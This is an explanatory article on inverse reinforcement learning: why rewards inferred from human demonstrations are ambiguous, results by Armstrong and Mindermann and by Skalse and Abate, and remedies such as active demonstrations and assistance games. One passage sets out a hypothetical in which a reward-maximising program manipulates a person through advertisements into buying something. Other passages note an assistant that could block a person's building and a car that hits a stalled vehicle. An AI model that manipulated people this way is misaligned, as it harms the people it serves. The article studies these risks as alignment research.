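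Then a stalled car blocks the right lane, and going round it takes five seconds in the middle lane. If a collision does not end the drive, as in the 2004 highway simulator, a program using the lane reward loses 5 points by going round and none by hitting the stalled car, so it hits the car. With the collision reward, the program loses 0.5 points on average by going round and 100 by staying in the lane, so it goes round.

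Mixtures of the two rewards also fit the recordings. Suppose each second in the right lane adds *a* points and a collision subtracts *c* points. The program goes round if 5*a* + 0.005*c* is less than *c*, which requires *c* to be more than about five times *a*. Recordings of an empty right lane, however long, contain no information about that ratio.

If the program drives only on the original road, the ambiguity is harmless, because the feature-matching guarantee of the 2004 algorithm covers both rewards. The guarantee doesn't extend to a road with a stalled car on it, and recordings of good drivers rarely contain the dangerous situations that would distinguish the two rewards.

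The ambiguity also matters when researchers want to know what a person values. Skalse and Abate distinguish this purpose from imitation, where any reward that helps produce the right behaviour is good enough. The study of altruism in the cooking game, for example, depended on inferring the correct reward, because the researchers reused the players' values in a simulation about giving away money.

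### How a learned reward can fail to transfer

Potential shaping does not change the optimal policy in any environment if the reward depends on the state the car reaches. Many algorithms, however, learn a reward for each state-action pair. The shaping term then contains the expected potential of the next state, which depends on the dynamics.

In the example with potentials, such an algorithm could learn that steering right from the middle lane is worth 9 points. On ice, the car may turn its wheels but stay in the middle lane. It would earn 9 points for every attempt, or a discounted total of 90 with γ = 0.9, so the best policy could be to keep steering right without changing lanes.

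Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard methods can guarantee that the learned reward yields optimal policies when the dynamics or the discount factor changes, even with unlimited data and a correct model of the expert. This weakens the main argument for learning rewards, that they transfer better than policies. For example, demonstrations on dry roads may not determine the reward weights that a planner needs on wet ones.

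### Aims and mistakes

A driver who brakes late in the rain may value speed more than safety, or may misjudge the stopping distance. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observation alone can never decide between such explanations. They describe a person as a reward R paired with a *planner* p, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward belongs to some pair that fits, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π.

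Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and they find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and follows π whatever the reward is.
- The person earns a point for each action that π prescribes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
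- The person loses a point for each action that π prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Their argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits also describes π, since running the planner on the reward produces it. No pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself.
2. Each absurd pair needs only a description of π and a few more lines of code, so it is about as simple as a pair can be.
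3. A reasonable pair needs more information than π, because it must also specify how far each action falls short of what the person wanted.

The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account of these people has to include how strong that bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake, which suggests that behaviour alone does not determine which actions are mistakes.

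Choosing the simplest explanation of the demonstrations doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. If a planner that maximizes reward R fits the demonstrations, so does one that minimizes −R, and the extra minus signs barely lengthen the program. For example, a driver who brakes late might be trying to crash and failing.

Recordings from more environments could have settled the question about the stalled car, but they can't rule out the absurd pairs, which predict every action correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking inside the decision process might help. In their example, Alice calls a bet in poker. She may want to win money and think her cards are better than Bob's, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his are better. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand. How she decides would show which reward is right, but only to someone who already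 knows what each part of the process represents.

#### Objections to the argument

A program's length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is a single character. Their result applies to languages that can express basic operations briefly, such as putting a minus sign in front of a reward or picking the largest number in a list. They also consider counting a program's running time along with its length, but this does not help, because a planner that ignores the reward runs about as fast as the policy it produces. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three absurd pairs, but not pairs that use one absurd explanation in some states and another in the rest.

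A more practical objection is that people judge each other's aims and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these "normative assumptions" cannot come from observation alone.

Engineers can therefore still infer rewards if they make suitable assumptions. In the highway experiments, they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of a few features and that the driver was trying to make it large. The first assumption generally rules out a reward that gives a point for each action π prescribes, and the second rules out the backwards planner. Both are fairly safe for a competent driver on an ordinary road. They are less safe for tasks in which people repeatedly make the same mistake, because a program designed to allow only for random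 errors will infer that the person wanted the result.

Engineers can also learn the planner from data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour, including behaviour that is far from optimal. This training needs examples with known rewards, so the normative assumptions enter through them.

### Wrong models of the demonstrator

Whatever planner engineers assume, real people will differ from it to some extent. Skalse and Abate work out which differences the three most common models can tolerate. The optimal model assumes that the person always takes a best action. The Boltzmann model assumes that

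P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the expected score after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. The maximum causal entropy model, which is related to the method for taxi routes, assumes that the person trades reward against keeping their actions varied.

| Model | Still finds the right optimal policies if | Still ranks all policies correctly if |
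|---|---|---|
| Optimal | there is no error in the model | not possible even with a correct model |
| Boltzmann | the person takes the best action most often in every state, and every action sometimes | only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple condition known | only the weight on variety is wrong |

The Boltzmann model can therefore handle many kinds of mistakes as long as the best action remains the most common one, but it fails when a driver usually brakes too late in the rain.

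None of the models tolerates any error in the assumed discount factor or dynamics if the learned reward must have exactly the right optimal policies. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error would at least produce a similar ranking of policies.

#### How small an error can matter

Two years later, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that there is no such guarantee. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. However small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics, the distance between the learned reward and the true one can reach about 0.5, which they describe as very large.

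In the example with potentials, the 9 points for moving into the right lane and the later losses cancel exactly at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.91, the losses total 10.1, leaving −1.1 points. If the right lane's potential is 10,000 instead of 10, the remainder is about −1,100, enough to outweigh any ordinary preference. Behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9 is the same with either potential, so we cannot tell from recordings which one is part of the person's reward.

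Small errors in the estimated policy can also matter. Suppose a person following the Boltzmann model, with β = 1, values one action 0.01 points more than the only alternative. They choose it 50.25 percent of the time, and would choose it 49.75 percent of the time if the preference were reversed. The gap between these percentages would reach two standard errors only after about 40,000 choices. A planner given the reversed reward would choose the worse action every time.

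These results describe worst cases. In the last example, each wrong choice loses the person only 0.01 points, and there is no evidence that people's rewards contain enormous shaping terms. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, if the true reward is still among them. But a program can be wrong about more than the discount factor and the dynamics. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman, Shah and Dragan, who found that wrong assumptions about a person's options are catastrophic in some cases. For instance, if the next lane was blocked but the program treats it as open, it may infer that the driver likes to stay behind trucks.

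Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give a more encouraging result in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their setting, a wrong model of the expert adds a loss only proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed behaviour. The two results are compatible because they measure the score the learned policy loses, not the distance between rewards. They also assume that the program knows the dynamics and that the weights are limited in size, which rules out enormous shaping terms.

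### Demonstrations in several environments

Recording a driver on a road with a stalled car can reveal whether the driver cares about lanes or collisions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied when this approach works in general in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. If experts follow the maximum entropy model, demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough, can determine the reward up to a constant, because shaping terms that don't affect behavior in one environment do affect it in the other.

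Demonstrations are expensive, so Villin and colleagues let the program choose where the expert should give them:

1. The expert demonstrates the task in each available environment in turn, and the program makes a first estimate of the reward.
2. The program calculates which environment would add the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.
3. The expert gives a demonstration there, the program updates its estimate, and the procedure returns to step 2.

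They tested this on randomly generated problems with 20 states, five actions and ten training environments. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the largest loss in 1,000 new environments. The training environments differed from each other to a similar degree in one set of tests, while some were much more alike than others in the second set. The table gives the losses multiplied by 100.

| Method | Similar differences | Mixed differences |
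|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, environments chosen by the program | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Learned reward, all environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Learned reward, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse in new environments than a policy copied from demonstrations in that same environment. The usual argument for learning rewards predicts the opposite. Rewards learned in several environments did better, but when the environments differed in a mix of ways, they improved only slightly on cloning unless the program chose the environments. When all the training environments revealed the same information about the reward, every method performed similarly on them, so one environment was enough.

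In another test, the program could choose among 100 small mazes. With 20 demonstrations, a version that skipped step 1 did as well as a program that took the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In those mazes the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the squares within reach were worth the same.

All the experts were programs that followed the assumed model exactly, and the environments were small enough to solve exactly. The method also must compute a separate policy for each environment. More demonstrations cannot supply a part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. For road driving, engineers would have to stage obstructions safely or record them in a simulator. However many environments they use, they still need an assumption about which actions are mistakes.

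### Planning with a probability distribution over rewards

If engineers cannot arrange more demonstrations, the program can plan with several rewards at once. Bayesian methods give each possible reward a starting probability, then update it according to how well that reward predicts the recordings. If the lane reward and the collision reward start at 50 percent each, they stay there, because both predict the recordings perfectly. With the stalled car ahead, staying in the lane scores +5 under the lane reward and −100 under the collision reward, an average of −47.5. Going around the car scores 0 and −0.5, an average of −0.25, so the program goes around it.

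Under the average reward, staying in the lane is better if the probability of the collision reward is below about 5 percent. A more cautious planner also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this on a small grid where the program has fairly accurate estimates of the reward for every tile but one. Using the average reward, the route through that tile is worth 8.0 and the route around it 5.2, so the program goes through. When it subtracts two standard deviations from each reward, the route through the tile is worth only 2.7, and the program goes around.

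The cautious route here is worth 2.8 points less on average. The engineers also have to choose the starting probabilities and how much to subtract. The example shows how the method works but gives little evidence about harder tasks, since it has only one unknown tile and the program is given an accurate model of the expert's errors.

If the assumed planner is wrong, the probabilities will be wrong too. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a program can then make disastrous decisions with high confidence. They also describe a danger that arises when a program can influence the person whose reward it is inferring, for example through manipulative advertisements. Suppose that leaving the person alone scores 10 points, while manipulating them into buying something scores 9 if they don't really want it and 200 if they do. Even if there is only a 1 percent chance that they want it, manipulation scores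 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200 ≈ 10.9 on average, so a program that maximises the average score will manipulate them.

### Limiting the worst loss

A program can also ignore probabilities and choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. At speed, the car can't stay behind the stalled car, so it must again either hit it or go round. Hitting it scores 99.5 points less than going round under the collision reward, while going round scores 5 points less than hitting it under the lane reward. The program therefore goes round, however unlikely the collision reward is.

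Syed and Schapire's game algorithm uses a similar idea. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) also seeks a policy that performs well under any reward in a given class. It covers the realistic case where the learner cannot reproduce the expert's policy exactly.

The protection covers only rewards in the class, and it weakens as the class grows. If the engineers allow for drivers who are bad at getting what they want, the recordings no longer rule out a reward of +100 for a collision, like that of the "nasty" driver in the 2004 experiment. Hitting the stalled car and going round it can then each lose 99.5 points, depending on which reward is correct. The program's best option is to toss a coin, which limits the average loss to about 50 points.

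Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general theorem by Everitt and colleagues. If the recordings rule out no rewards, every policy has at least half the largest possible loss under some reward. A worst-case bound is therefore useful only after engineers have ruled out most rewards by other means. Syed and Schapire did this in their simulations by specifying in advance that collisions were bad.

### Letting the machine ask and be corrected

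The remaining remedy is to involve the person while the machine works. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has a reason to learn it and the person has a reason to teach it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an expert acts as they would alone, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the person in this game should not always do so.

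For instance, a cook who wants soup might start with the one ingredient that no other recipe uses, even if a different order would be just as quick. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested this behaviour on a simulated cooking task with three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes. Pairs that taught and interpreted this way did better than pairs in which the robot used standard inverse reinforcement learning. According to the paper, the method was still far from working in the real world.

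#### A building assistant in Minecraft

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier experiments had used fewer than 20. A person sees the plan of a house and starts to build it, and the assistant has to infer the plan from the person's actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

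With a simulated person, the assistant built 26 percent of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3 percent. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. When the assistant built a wall too high and the person removed one block, the assistant removed the others.

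This is good evidence that a machine can learn from corrections in a fairly complex task, but the researchers had fixed the form of the reward. They gave the assistant the information that the goal was a house and that each correct block was worth one point, so it only had to infer which house.

It also needed an accurate model of the person, so a wrong model is a problem here too. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with people's recorded play. The models that assumed people build almost optimally predicted their actions badly and built much faster than people do. The researchers got the best assistants by combining planning with imitation of five people's play in 18 recorded games. They also warn against rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, because it might then prevent the person from building.

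#### The cost of computing and asking

Computing the best joint behaviour is difficult because the robot has to plan for everything it might learn later. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), this is still too slow while a robot is working, despite large improvements in the algorithms. The paper gives an exact solution for tasks where one step is enough to resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version with repeated interactions and presents efficient algorithms that guarantee about 63 percent of the best possible result. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most experts doubt.

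*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) takes a simpler approach, generating plain-language explanations of a robot's inferred preferences so that people can correct them. A driver who read "prefers the right lane" could reply that the car should avoid collisions and that the lane does not matter, before the car met a stalled vehicle. This works only if the person notices the error and the reward has a feature for whatever is missing.

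Answers and corrections are also behaviour, so a program needs assumptions about how they relate to what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.
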